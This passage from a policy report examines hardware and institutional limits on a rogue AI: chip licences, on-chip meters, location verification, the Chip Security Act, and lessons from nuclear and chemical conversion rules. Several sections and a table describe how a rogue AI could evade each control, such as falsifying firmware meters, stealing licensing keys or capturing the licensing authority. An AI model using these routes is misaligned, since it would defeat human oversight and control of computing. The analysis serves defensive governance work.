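Chips such as Nvidia's H100 check that their firmware carries the manufacturer's signature, and Ansari thinks measures like this could stop most companies. They would also stop an AI that broke into a data centre and tried to install its own firmware, but not an AI that put a flaw in firmware it wrote for the manufacturer, because the manufacturer would sign that firmware itself. Someone would have to find the flaw by reading the code, perhaps with help from a different AI. Researchers have repeatedly found ways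 to break commercial secure hardware, so a new design may also have flaws.

Ansari argues that chips need only be tamper-evident against states, not tamper-proof. Inspectors must be able to find traces of an attack later, as nuclear inspectors do. This works because a state would face consequences if caught. An AI attempting a takeover would care about getting caught only if it happened before the takeover was complete. Inspections every six months would find a break-in about three months after it happened, on average. That is far too late to stop the AI from using the chips, though it might be soon enough to stop it from converting a factory if the conversion takes eight months. A software-only attack might leave no physical traces.

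### Limiting a model that already exists

Most of the mechanisms Ansari reviews restrict training new models, and Ansari finds almost no work on restricting the use of finished ones. A rogue AI is a finished model, so a cap of 10²⁶ operations on any one training run would slow it down if it tried to train a successor, but it could still use the same amount of computing to run copies of itself. A model with a trillion parameters needs roughly two trillion operations to write each fragment of a word. With 10²⁶ operations, it could write 50 trillion fragments, enough to fill about 500 million books.

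Licences suit this opponent better, because the meter can count work of every kind. How well they hold depends on where the meter is. The cheapest version would reuse the H100's existing performance counters, but engineers built these for debugging, and firmware can access them. Ansari considers this the weakest option against a hostile user. An AI that could change the firmware might stop the count.

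A meter with its own circuits would remove that route. Petrie's security blocks and the second processor in flexHEG both work this way, but nobody has fabricated either one. Ansari also doubts that 40,000 transistors are enough for each of Petrie's blocks once engineers add protection against attacks that manipulate the chip's voltage or measure its power use. If each block needed ten times as many, 10,000 blocks would take up 5% of an H100's transistors instead of 0.5%. A designer worried only about a remote AI could leave out some of these protections, which are mainly for attackers with physical access to the chip, but the same chip would also have to resist smugglers.

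Limits on the links between chips are weaker than they appear, because some training methods rarely use those links. Ansari reports that one decentralised training run, INTELLECT-1, exchanged results only once every 38 minutes. Startups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections. Nobody yet knows whether these methods can scale to the largest models, but a rogue AI would have a strong incentive to improve them.

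Monitoring faces a similar problem. According to Ansari, software that watches power use, network traffic and other signs can recognise AI training with 95% accuracy across ten kinds of model. That figure applies only when customers aren't trying to fool the software, and nobody has systematically tested it against deliberate disguise. A rogue AI might not need a disguise, because a copy of a model would use much the same power and memory planning a takeover as answering customers' questions.

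Any limit on computing also weakens as AI systems learn to do more with less. Suppose the computing needed for some task halves every year. A chip slowed to 1% of its original speed could do the task as fast as before after about six and a half years. If AI researchers halved the requirement every two months, it would take about 13 months. Licences can therefore hold a rogue AI back for a while, but people would have to use that time to find and remove it.

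### How close each mechanism is to use

Ansari's April 2026 taxonomy covers 20 mechanisms: seven for monitoring, six for verification and seven for enforcement. It rates each on a four-step scale. "Currently deployable" mechanisms have working prototypes or are already in use. "Near-term" ones need engineering but no fundamental research. Those that "require R&D" are plausible but have no working prototype, and "speculative" ones are only concepts. Where published sources disagreed, Ansari chose the more cautious rating. The ratings are one researcher's reading of the literature, and secret work by chipmakers or governments might be further along.

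The table gives the ratings that matter most here. The last column is a judgement about a rogue AI, which Ansari doesn't consider.

| Mechanism | Ansari's rating | How a rogue AI on the chips might get past it |
|---|---|---|
| Metering on the chip | Requires R&D | Falsify the count, if firmware can reach the meter |
| Licence checks using today's commercial security features | Near-term | Find a flaw in the firmware, or obtain genuine licences |
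| Off-switches built into the circuits | Requires R&D | Obtain genuine licences, or plant a flaw in the design |
| Bandwidth limits in the chip | Speculative | Train with less communication, or run separate copies |
| Limits on cluster size outside the chip | Near-term | Take control of the network equipment, or run separate copies |
| Location checks in software | Near-term | Nothing to do, since the chips stay where they are |
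| Training runs that need several parties' approval | Speculative | Deceive enough of the parties, or avoid training |
| Suspension of a customer by a cloud company | Currently deployable | Take control of the company's own systems |
| On-site inspection | Currently deployable | Hide what the chips are computing, which a visitor can't see |

The mechanisms that are ready now mostly depend on people noticing something and acting, and mechanisms that work without human help are years away. Ansari cites an estimate that on-chip mechanisms need 18 months to 4 years of development by leading chip companies, then another 4 years to become widespread. If development started in January 2027, the mechanisms would be widespread between mid-2032 and the start of 2035. On Cotra's forecast, AI could be self-sufficient before then, so the limits might arrive too late.

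Rules for chips are practical only while a few companies make all the advanced ones, and Ansari estimates that this could end as early as 2032 or as late as 2036. A licence check could be added in firmware much sooner than in new circuits, but firmware is also the part of the chip that a rogue AI could most easily attack.

### Heim's doubts and the replies to them

Lennart Heim, a researcher who helped develop the idea of governing AI through its computing power, supports that approach but has reservations about building controls into chips. Ansari quotes a 2024 paper in which Girish Sastry, Heim and others called remote enforcement through hardware "highly speculative" and "unproven". They also warned that computing becomes somewhat harder to govern each year, as developers learn to train equally good models with fewer and cheaper chips. In other work, Heim and two colleagues warned that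 intrusive controls could infringe civil liberties and that centralised control of computing could entrench inequalities of power.

Heim has more confidence in cloud companies as checkpoints. They already record which chips each customer uses and for how long, and suspend customers who break their rules. Heim and colleagues rated both practices "highly feasible", but found that nobody could yet verify the details of a workload without looking at the customer's code or data.

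Supporters of chip controls have answers to some of these objections. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version of flexHEG is feasible, but admit that early versions may have to compromise on security. Ansari thinks the gap between today's commercial features and what a treaty would need is still large but narrowing, and wants governments to fund research without passing laws that assume it has already succeeded. On civil liberties, Petrie and colleagues point to their quorum of states and to location reports that don't identify the chip's owner. Ansari accepts that as the cost of training falls, limits on computing will eventually need support from tests of what models can do.

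Heim's reservations about readiness seem right, since nobody has a working prototype of the strongest designs. But cloud companies are a poor substitute when the danger is a rogue model. A company that trains a model on its own chips is both the provider and the customer, so no outsider can suspend it. And if the model has broken into the company's systems, it may be able to edit the records or restore its own access. So a check outside the company, in hardware the model can't reach, would still be worth having.

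### Who holds the keys

A good licensing scheme would make the licensing authority a much better target than the chip. Anyone with the authority's private key could write valid licences for every chip that accepts that key. A rogue AI would need to steal the key only once, or get control of the software that uses it, and its licences would then pass the chips' checks.

The AI could also use the licensing authority against everyone else. Suppose there are ten million licensed chips and a rogue AI controls 100,000 of them, or 1%. It captures the authority, renews its own licences and lets the others expire. The other 9.9 million chips fall to 1% of their speed and together do the work of 99,000 chips at full speed. The AI now has about half of the world's effective computing power without capturing any more chips. People who depended on AI to defend their networks would lose most of that help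 at the same moment.

An AI could also target the keys that identify individual chips. Nvidia fuses these keys into each H100 at manufacture. If a manufacturer kept copies and the AI stole them, it could sign false reports on behalf of any of those chips. The reports could make a whole data centre's chips appear to an auditor to be in the right place and running the right firmware.

A government could abuse the same powers without help from AI. It could refuse licences to a newspaper or an opposition party, or threaten to slow every chip in a country it was in a dispute with. Ansari warns that established AI companies might steer the rules against smaller rivals and open-source researchers, and that corrupt officials could misuse a registry of chips. Countries that import chips would probably object to a foreign-controlled off-switch in their data centres. Ansari rates remote disablement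 as technically in need of R&D and politically speculative, and points out that even the IAEA can't shut down a nuclear plant remotely. If some countries refused such chips and bought others, a rogue AI could run on those without a licence.

Dividing the authority among several bodies would help against both kinds of abuse, but nobody has built this either. Ansari lists open questions, including how to manage the keys, what happens when one party doesn't answer, and how much delay the extra signatures would add.

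### What the Chip Security Act would require

The rules governments are close to adopting are much more modest. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in the US Congress in May 2025, after the scale of chip smuggling became clear. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, the original bill would require high-performance AI chips to have "chip security mechanisms" before export, and would require exporters to report credible evidence of diversion or tampering.

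The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version with a slower timetable in March 2026. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) compares the two versions. The last column of the table shows the latest date for each step if the March text became law in December 2026.

| Step | May 2025 | March 2026 | Latest date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security mechanisms for exported chips | 180 days | 1 year | December 2027 |
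| Rule on reporting diversion and tampering | 180 days | 1 year | December 2027 |
| Assessment of stronger mechanisms | 1 year | 2 years | December 2028 |
| Stronger mechanisms, if the Commerce Department finds them appropriate | Mandatory | Optional, within 2 years of the assessment | December 2030 |

The Commerce Department would choose the mechanism, which could be software, firmware, hardware or something physical, including periodic audits at the buyer's site. Rehman objects that "periodic" audits don't have to be random or at short notice, so a cheating owner could prepare for them. The department could also keep a record of the location and user of every exported advanced chip, but wouldn't have to.

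Congress hasn't passed the Act yet, though it probably will soon. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported that members moved in July 2026 to include it in the annual defence bill with two other measures on chip exports, and that the Chinese government denounced the plan as a threat to global supply chains. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to the plan on 3 December. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported that he was the last lawmaker whose approval it needed, and that Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century. Negotiators also softened one of the companion measures, the MATCH Act, so that ASML would need American permission to service restricted machines in China instead of facing an outright ban.

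The chip industry has given mixed signals about whether the tracking can work. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who cosponsored the Act, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia representatives had privately said they could do the tracking. Foster said the representatives never put this in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond to requests for comment.

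Nvidia has since partly confirmed it. On 30 November it announced that non-US cloud companies renting out its chips would have to use Fleet Intelligence, its software for verifying which chips a customer has and where they are. The tool already covers more than 100,000 chips, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). But Nvidia didn't say when the requirement would take effect or what would happen to companies that refused.

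### What location checks can find

The best recent evidence on these methods comes from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). In *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026), CSET researcher Jacob Feldgoise explains the findings of a report written with Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen. One estimate is that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025, enough to match the computing power of one or two of the largest AI supercomputers in early 2026. The true figure is uncertain because investigators don't know how much smuggling they have missed. The total would be twice what they have found if they detected half of the smuggled chips, and ten times as much if they detected a tenth.

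Smuggling is easy partly because a chip may pass through a server maker, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user. In *Covert Compute*, Kondi (2026) traced restricted chips to China through university purchases and shipments via Southeast Asia. According to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, the US agency that enforces the export rules has so few resources that stopping the trade has been almost impossible.

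CSET compared five kinds of location check: physical inspections, chips sent in by mail, video inspections, inventory software and geolocation. A method had to be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable, and only physical inspections and geolocation by timed signals met all four criteria. CSET then compared the costs of these two methods in more than 10 million simulated scenarios. Inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar than timed signals in any scenario, but CSET would still use inspections to follow up suspicious results.

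Timed signals can locate a chip to within about 20 miles at best, Voltgrid News reports, citing CSET's work, so they can't reliably distinguish between nearby data centres. They also can't show who is using a chip. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues that a chip in Singapore might be running ordinary services for an American company, or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China. This is a serious gap for someone chasing smugglers, but a chip in the wrong country is still a useful lead. If the concern is a rogue AI, the question is who is using the chip, and its location reveals almost nothing about that.

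The Chip Security Act and Nvidia's new requirement are therefore measures against smuggling, not loss of control. Both apply only to chips outside the United States, so neither would cover a model that went rogue in an American data centre. Neither slows or stops a chip. The lack of an off-switch helps make the Act acceptable, because an abusive government would have little to misuse, but it also means that people could not use the Act to shut down a rogue AI. The Act's supporters at the Center for AI Safety answer fears of surveillance by saying that location data would stay with companies unless they found credible evidence of diversion or tampering. They also deny that the Act resembles the Clipper Chip, a 1990s encryption device with a built-in way for the American government to read messages.

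The Act could still help indirectly, because the optional record of exported chips would let officials respond faster in an emergency. The assessment of stronger mechanisms could also lead to controls that do restrict what a chip can do, although 2030 is late for those.

Foster plans to go further with a bill in 2027 that would require a licence to operate an advanced chip. The chip could connect only after its licence was verified. Whether this would restrain a rogue AI depends on whether the licences expire, which matters much less for smuggling. If each chip needed a licence only at first connection, an AI that took over the chip later would already have permission to use it.

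## Lessons from nuclear and chemical plants designed to resist conversion

Nobody has built the strongest chip limits yet, so they can't be tested. Governments have more experience with nuclear and chemical plants. Since 1946, they have looked for ways to use both for peaceful purposes while making converting them to weapons production slow and conspicuous.

### What denaturing promised

In January 1946, a State Department committee under Dean Acheson asked five consultants, chaired by David Lilienthal, how the world could control atomic energy. *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), known as the Acheson–Lilienthal report, began with the problem of convertibility. Peaceful and military programmes needed the same materials and plants for much of the process, so a country's promise not to build bombs would rest on little except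 its good faith.

The consultants unanimously rejected inspection as the sole safeguard. They cited an estimate that a single plant for enriching uranium by diffusion would need 300 inspectors. They thought the work would be dreary and that the inspectors would cause resentment by questioning everyone. Inspectors who did no research of their own would also fall behind the technology and could not search intelligently for a kind of factory they had never heard of.

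The consultants proposed that an international authority own everything dangerous, including uranium mines, enrichment plants and the reactors that make plutonium. Countries could run the rest. Nobody would then have to judge a mine owner's motives, because any uranium mine outside the authority would be a danger signal. The consultants also required such signals to come early enough for other countries to respond before a conversion was complete.

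To make more activities safe enough for countries to run, the consultants suggested denaturing the fuel, which meant mixing the explosive material with another isotope of the same element. The mixture would still run a reactor but would not readily make a bomb. Isotopes of an element differ in weight but behave the same way chemically, so ordinary chemistry could not separate them again. That would take a smaller plant of the kind built at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, during the war.

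The reactor's design would add a second barrier. A reactor can turn fresh uranium or thorium into new bomb material, so this one would have no place to insert any. Nobody could remove its iron or lead structural parts to make room. An owner who wanted weapons would have to shut the reactor down, clean the radioactive waste out of the fuel, remove the denaturant and build a weapons plant. The consultants thought it might take two or three years to make a few weapons from one reactor's fuel.

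But only the dangerous plants could make fuel for the safe reactors. Barnard and colleagues calculated that each kilowatt from a safe reactor would require about one kilowatt from a dangerous one, so the authority would have to keep about half of all atomic power. Fixed-function machines similarly depend on the versatile machine tools that make them, which someone has to run.

### Why confidence in denaturing faded

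Time called denaturing the "heart & soul" of the report. Twelve days after publishing the report, the State Department (1946) released a statement by twelve Manhattan Project scientists that lowered expectations for denaturing. Two of them, Oppenheimer and Charles Thomas, had helped write the report.

The scientists estimated that a country would need one to three years to build a separation plant and process enough denatured material for a significant number of bombs, but only some months if it already had a plant. Without reasonable assurance that no such plant existed, it would be unwise to count on even one year. In some cases, denatured material could still be used to make a bomb, though a much less effective one.

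The length of the delay therefore depended on what else the country owned. Examining the fuel could not reveal this, so someone had to look for separation plants.

Better technology later made that search harder. The 1946 report said that separation plants were huge and would probably stay that way, though this was "not a law of nature". Gas centrifuges have since made much smaller plants possible. *Proliferation Resistance* (Pilat, 2009) notes that secret centrifuge plants are hard to detect and that A. Q. Khan's smuggling network spread the technology. Similarly, an AI that found a quicker way to retool a factory would shorten the factory's built-in delay.

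The IAEA's nuclear inspection rules still reflect part of the idea. They treat uranium as much harder to use in a bomb if less than 20% of its atoms are uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. For plutonium, the IAEA uses the same 8-kilogram threshold for nearly every mixture of isotopes, so an owner who denatured plutonium would usually gain nothing under the rules.

### Built-in features and outside safeguards

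The IAEA calls the general property proliferation resistance. It includes any feature of a nuclear energy system that hinders a state from diverting nuclear material, producing it in secret or misusing technology to get nuclear weapons. Some of this resistance is intrinsic: it comes from the technical design, such as the use of low-enriched fuel. The rest is extrinsic and comes from states' decisions and commitments, such as accepting inspections or controlling exports.

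The IAEA's *INPRO Collaborative Project* treats both kinds as essential but neither as sufficient. It also distinguishes resistance from risk. Resistance measures how hard it would be to follow a path to a weapon, whatever the state intends, so a plant can score well and still be dangerous if a government is determined to misuse it.

Pilat, who worked at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, argues more bluntly that hopes for a technical solution have recurred since 1946 "with little practical consequence", because most states could process the material and remove any barrier the designers had added. Design can still delay them and raise their expenses, particularly if they lack advanced technology, and it may stop many terrorists and thieves.

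A barrier can also hinder inspectors. Spent fuel's radioactivity makes it harder to steal, so some designers have proposed keeping plutonium mixed with other radioactive elements. But the radiation also interferes with the measurements inspectors use to check whether any plutonium is missing. A robot controller would create a similar problem if it were sealed so well that even inspectors couldn't open it. Pilat favored putting more effort into designing plants that are easier and cheaper to inspect, but acknowledged that nobody had yet shown what this would cost or how well it would work.

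### From conversion time to an inspection date

The IAEA links the two kinds of protection through its official conversion times. Under the rules in its 2001 glossary, it tries to detect a diversion within roughly the conversion time, which determines how often inspectors visit.

Highly enriched uranium (HEU) is enriched to 20% or more, and low-enriched uranium (LEU) to less than 20%. Fresh HEU metal takes 7 to 10 days to convert into weapon components, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) aims to detect a diversion within a month. LEU takes 3 to 12 months to convert, and the detection goal is a year. Staying below 20% can therefore reduce inspections from twelve rounds a year to one. The IAEA may allow longer intervals in a country where it has found no sign of undeclared material or activities.

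Inspections at these intervals would often reveal a loss only after the material could have been converted. If a state removed HEU metal on a random day and inspectors came every 30 days, they would discover the loss within 10 days only a third of the time, even if every inspection revealed missing material. For LEU with a conversion time of 3 months, yearly inspections would be soon enough in only a quarter of cases. Seals and cameras can reveal a theft between visits, but the inspections alone match the long end of the conversion times better than the short end.

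Detection also leaves no time for a response if it comes on the day the conversion ends. Let *C* be the conversion time, *R* the time people need to stop the conversion once they find it, and *I* the interval between inspections. In the worst case the conversion starts just after an inspection, so people can be sure of stopping it only if

$$I \le C - R.$$

For a factory that takes 8 months to convert and 3 months to stop, inspectors would have to come at least every 5 months, even if they recognised a conversion as soon as they saw one. The IAEA doesn't assume that nuclear inspectors will catch everything. When it plans how many items to sample, it counts a 90% chance of detection as "high" and a 20% chance as "low".

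### Taking bomb fuel out of research reactors

The longest practical test of a built-in barrier is the replacement of highly enriched uranium in research reactors, which supply neutrons for experiments and making medical isotopes. The United States began a programme to convert these reactors to low-enriched uranium in 1978.

In December 2025 the US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) announced the 111th success in ending the use of highly enriched uranium (HEU), an average of a little over two a year, in *111th reactor conversion advances nuclear nonproliferation and innovation in partnership with Japan* (2025). The total includes reactors that shut down instead of converting. It probably also includes some plants that aren't reactors, since an earlier total of 109 in NNSA's *Qualification of New LEU Fuels for Research Reactors* included five facilities that make medical isotopes.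 In an IAEA count reported in World Nuclear News' *IAEA highlights work to convert research reactors*, 71 reactors had converted, 28 had shut down and 72 still ran on HEU. More than a quarter of the reactors that had stopped using HEU had closed, and some of them might have closed anyway.

The programme made stolen fuel harder to turn into a bomb. The IAEA's threshold for a possible bomb is 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in HEU but 75 kilograms in LEU. A thief would need about 27 kilograms of uranium enriched to 93%, or about 380 kilograms enriched to just under 20%, which would then need further enrichment. The National Academies' *Reducing the Use of Highly Enriched Uranium in Civilian Research Reactors* (2016) favours eliminating HEU over guarding it for this reason. Guards have to succeed every day for as long as a reactor holds HEU, and removing the HEU ends that need.

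The main burdens of switching to less enriched fuel were time and engineering. Uranium enriched to just under 20% contains about a fifth as much uranium-235, the isotope that sustains the chain reaction, as the same mass of uranium enriched to 93%, so designers have to pack in nearly five times as much uranium. An existing fuel was dense enough for many reactors, but two reactor cores at Kyoto University needed a new one, a uranium-molybdenum alloy that American and Japanese researchers developed with help from South Korea and France. The NNSA reports that the new fuel maintains the reactor's performance, but the project took a decade, and the facility, which had paused operations in 2021, still needed regulatory approval to restart.

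The most powerful reactors have been the hardest to convert. According to the NNSA, many of those still unconverted have demands that no approved low-enriched uranium (LEU) fuel can meet. *Reactor conversions need time not more money*, in Physics Today, gave 2032 as the planned date for converting the last of six American ones, and later slides from the US nuclear regulator, the NRC, set out four more years of fuel tests. The operators of Belgium's BR2 reactor submitted a safety assessment for the new fuel in 2026, according to gHale's *Operating Reactor on Lower Enriched Nuclear Fuel* (2026). The first fuel plates for converting a reactor in Munich were made from depleted uranium, according to World Nuclear News' *Fuel plates milestone for FRM-II conversion* (2026).

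Operators gave up highly enriched uranium where a substitute did the same job, but kept it where switching would have hurt their research. If limits on AI chips followed this pattern, operators of the clusters that train the most capable models would adopt them last. But owners replace AI chips every few years, while a reactor may run for half a century, so a new chip design could spread without anyone having to refit old chips.

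### Turning weapons plants to civilian use

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, restricts conversion in the opposite direction, from weapons production to peaceful use. By default, a country must physically destroy a chemical weapons plant, including its ordinary buildings and equipment. Under Article V, reproduced on the website Lewik, a country may ask to convert a plant only in "exceptional cases of compelling need", and all the treaty's members decide together whether to allow it.

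Article V also defines success. A converted plant must be no easier to turn back to weapons than any other peaceful plant that doesn't handle the most dangerous chemicals. The detailed conditions are in OPCW's *Destruction of Chemical Weapons Production Facilities and Its Verification*, an annex published by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which enforces the treaty:

- The owner must destroy all specialised equipment and remove any feature that distinguishes the buildings from ordinary ones.
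- The plant may not make, process or use chemicals on the treaty's two most restricted lists, which include nerve agents and the ingredients for them.
- It may not make other highly toxic chemicals, or do anything else that needs special equipment for highly toxic or corrosive substances, unless the organisation's executive council finds no risk to the treaty.
- The owner had to finish within six years of the treaty taking effect, or of joining it for countries that joined late.
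- For ten years afterwards, inspectors may enter at any time, see every area and take samples. The council then decides what further checks to make.

The ban on special equipment for toxic chemicals provides much of the protection against conversion. A plant with corrosion-resistant vessels and sealed ventilation could switch to making nerve agents more quickly than one without them, even if it had only made pesticides before. So the negotiators restricted the equipment a plant could have, as well as its products.

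Another rule, in the OPCW annex, uses conversion time directly. A country may temporarily use a weapons plant to destroy old weapons only if restarting weapons production there would take at least as long as it would at a plant that was closed and under maintenance. Closing a plant means disconnecting its equipment, bolting solid plates over its pipes and cutting the roads and railways that heavy transport would use. The rule sets no fixed number of months, which makes it easier to apply to plants that differ widely.

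These conditions show what negotiators thought they needed, but don't prove that a converted plant would resist a government determined to convert it back. The ten years of access suggest the negotiators didn't trust the physical changes alone.

### Where the comparison breaks down

The treaties deal with states that might cheat. A rogue AI might run the machines, keep the records and control the cameras in the plant it wanted to convert. IAEA inspectors worry about states that borrow uranium from another site for an inspection or substitute dummy fuel, but they can check with their own instruments. An inspector who relied on a factory's own sensors would see whatever the AI chose to show.

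Uranium is also much easier to account for than computing. An inspector can weigh it and measure its enrichment, and if a thief takes 25 kilograms, the store is 25 kilograms short. If an AI copies itself to another data centre, nothing is missing from the first. Power meters can reveal a large cluster of chips, but Ansari points out that they can't by themselves distinguish AI training from a climate simulation or financial modelling. Nobody has published how often they would raise a false alarm. This is a serious difficulty for any chip agreement based on nuclear inspection.

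Robots and factories are closer to nuclear plants in this respect, because people can count machines. The 1946 idea of treating possession as the danger signal could work for some of them. If a plant relied on local keys, its owner could ban humanoids from the building, since a humanoid could turn the keys. An inspector could check the ban by walking through the building. A rule that allowed humanoids only for cleaning would be much harder to check, because the inspector would need to know what the robots did between inspections.

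The chemical treaty's standard is harder to apply here. It requires that a converted plant be no more dangerous than an ordinary one, which makes sense if ordinary plants are acceptable, but an ordinary robot factory may be just what a rogue AI needs.

A company worried about its own AI has an advantage over nuclear inspectors. A state may resent inspectors and try to restrict them, but the company's owners would want inspectors to find any conversion and could let them go anywhere. The company would lose this advantage if the AI had already won over its managers.

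### Whether barriers worked without inspection

None of these programmes relied on built-in barriers alone to stop states. The 1946 consultants wanted an international owner with inspectors, and the scientists who explained denaturing said it could not provide adequate safety by itself. The IAEA can inspect low-enriched fuel less often, but it still has to inspect it. It is hard to say how much the barriers contributed, because they always operated alongside treaties, threats and inspections, and states had their own reasons for not building bombs.

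The best case for barriers without inspection is the theft of low-enriched uranium. Someone who stole it from a university reactor couldn't enrich it, even if no inspector ever came. But the barrier works only because the thief can't get access to an enrichment plant, which governments guard and inspect.

A rogue AI would fall between the thief and the state. It might know as much about engineering as any government, but at first it might control only one factory or data centre. A fixed-function machine would hinder it until it had the tools to make a different one. Once it could give orders to a well-equipped machine shop, it would be closer to a state with a separation plant. The delay could then shrink from years to months, which is another reason to protect machine shops first.

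Built-in barriers also give people more time between inspections. If an owner paid for changes that lengthened a factory's conversion time from 8 months to 12, and people still needed 3 months to stop a conversion, inspectors could come every 9 months instead of every 5. If nobody inspected the factory, the changes would only delay the AI by four months.

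## What it would cost, and whether competitors would skip it

Owners would have to pay for longer conversion times without knowing whether a rogue AI would ever try to take their plants. Some limits would cost almost nothing, but others would slow an economy so much that a rival without those limits could overtake it.

### Chips

Nobody has built a chip with the strongest limits, so the closest measurements come from confidential computing, a security mode on existing chips that encrypts data as it travels. FlexHEG would need some of the same machinery, although the mode is neither a licence nor an off-switch. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) compared the same models on one eight-chip Nvidia machine with the mode on and off. Serving a large model to customers slowed by about 1.5% on four chips and 3% on eight, while training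 slowed by 10 to 13%. Asad and Grunseid work for a company called Confidential.ai, but *The Serialized Bridge* (2026) likewise found that a chip's own arithmetic stays within about 0.2% of its normal speed.

Communication accounts for nearly all of the slowdown. Each instruction from the host computer to the chip crosses an encrypted channel and takes 15.7 microseconds instead of about 3.5. In a test with about 181 instructions per step, each step took 2.4 times as long. Sending the instructions as one prepared batch cut the slowdown to 4%. A badly configured system can lose 30 to 40% of its speed this way for no benefit. Batching doesn't help much with training, where the delay comes from encrypting the results that chips constantly exchange.

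The developers who train the largest models, and who are racing each other, would therefore lose the most speed. Checking a licence twice a day should slow a chip less than encrypting all its traffic. A processor that inspects everything might slow it more, but Ansari found no published research on how much.

The equipment itself looks fairly cheap. *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* (Cankaya) estimates that devices for copying a sample of the traffic inside a data centre would add 0.2 to 1.5% to its cost. That pays only for monitoring. The cost would rise again if two hostile blocs each insisted on adding their own guard processor to every chip. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) suggests that going from 5% to 10% wouldn't be fatal, though the numbers are only illustrative.

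Delay could easily cost more than equipment. Carnegie Endowment's *The Compute Coalition* estimates that opening a 100-megawatt American data centre a year late would cost more than $500 million over its life, or more than 5% of its value. At that rate, waiting three months for approved chips would cost about $125 million. Licensing also adds the risk of permanently disabled chips. Petrie warns that an attacker could cause this by destroying every copy of the signing keys, and recommends keeping encrypted backups in several places.

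Official figures leave out most of the cost. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the government will spend $12 million by 2031, mainly on ten extra staff, and that companies will spend less than $214 million a year on reporting. It doesn't price the security mechanisms, because exporters already need a licence and the office doesn't count new licence conditions as a mandate. An amendment submitted to the House Rules Committee (2026) in June would have required a study of what the mechanisms would cost.

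### One general robot or several narrow ones

Whether specialised robots cost more than humanoids depends on how much of the day each one is used. Suppose, for illustration, that a specialised machine costs $20,000 and a humanoid $50,000. A workshop with three jobs, each taking a third of the day, could buy one humanoid for $50,000 or three specialised machines for $60,000. A factory where each job lasts all day would need three humanoids for $150,000 or three specialised machines for $60,000. A rule favouring specialised machines would probably cost most in homes, small workshops and building sites, where the work is varied and intermittent.

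RethinkX's *Why will the humanoid form dominate rather than specialized robots?* (2026) argues for general-purpose robots because humanoids fit into buildings designed for people and can learn from recordings of people at work. A software update could also move one from a factory to a kitchen the next day and to a construction site the day after. That flexibility is a selling point, but it would also make the robots useful to a rogue AI. RethinkX expects humanoids' advantage to last about a decade, after which specialised designs may make sense again for many jobs.

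Policy Gradients' *The Manufacturing of the Future Won't Be Human-Shaped* describes humanoid robots as a stopgap. When factories first replaced steam engines with electric motors, they kept the old layout and gained little. The large gains came after engineers rearranged the machines around the flow of production. Putting humanoids into jobs designed for people may be a similar half-measure.

This supports Drexler's argument that specialised production is often cheaper, but it doesn't mean the cheapest machines will be hard to redirect. Like Binder, Policy Gradients predicts that AI will make industrial robots much cheaper to set up for new work, perhaps with one central AI coordinating a whole factory. Buyers would then get robot arms with a narrow physical form but very flexible controls. A local key could restore some protection, but a buyer who only wanted cheap production would have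 no reason to ask for one.

Today's prices don't show whether specialised robots are cheaper than general-purpose ones. Sobolik, in *Embodied AI*, contrasts the Roomba with ANYmal, a four-legged robot that inspects oil rigs and substations. Both are specialised, but the Roomba sells for hundreds of dollars and ANYmal for hundreds of thousands. Singer and Zvenyhorodskyi (2025) also point out that many humanoids can still do only narrow tasks, such as waving at visitors from a reception desk.

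### Manual steps and smaller plants

Suppose a chip plant sells $5 billion of chips a year and pays 200 technicians $150,000 each to do a step by hand. Their pay comes to $30 million, or 0.6% of sales. If the manual step also leaves the plant idle for an extra 2% of the time, the plant loses $100 million in sales.

In a fast-growing industry, this cost would become a limit on growth. ASML has about two support engineers for each of its 5,000 lithography machines. If a law preserved that ratio while the number of machines doubled every year, the industry would need 320,000 engineers after five years and about 10 million after ten. Companies would be lobbying to change the law long before then. A rule that required people only for assembling or approving new production lines would need far fewer workers at first, but that number would also have to grow unless each worker took responsibility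 for more and more machines.

Dispersal loses economies of scale. Chemical engineers often assume that the cost of a plant rises with the 0.6 power of its capacity. On that assumption, replacing one plant with *n* smaller ones of the same total capacity multiplies the cost by

$$n \times \left(\frac{1}{n}\right)^{0.6} = n^{0.4}.$$

Two half-sized plants would cost 32% more than one, and ten small ones about two and a half times as much. The rule suits tanks and pipes better than data centres, which are mostly rows of identical racks. But each new data centre would have to wait for its own permits and grid connection, and the Carnegie Endowment found that delay very expensive. Dividing authority over an existing site is probably much cheaper, since it takes separate control systems and staff but no second building.

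### What a slower doubling means in a race

An economy that doubles every 12 months is 32 times larger after five years. One that doubles every 15 months is only 16 times larger. If two countries start at the same size, with doubling times of *D* and a longer *D′* years, then after *t* years the slower one has this fraction of the faster one's output:

$$2^{-t\left(\frac{1}{D}-\frac{1}{D'}\right)}.$$

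In a simple model where an economy reinvests everything it makes, if capital costs 10% more for the same output, each doubling takes about 10% longer. The table compares a country that accepts the costs above with an unrestricted rival whose economy doubles every year.

| Extra cost of all capital | Doubling time | Growth in five years | Size compared with rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 months | 32 times | 100% |
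| 1% | 12.1 months | 31 times | 97% |
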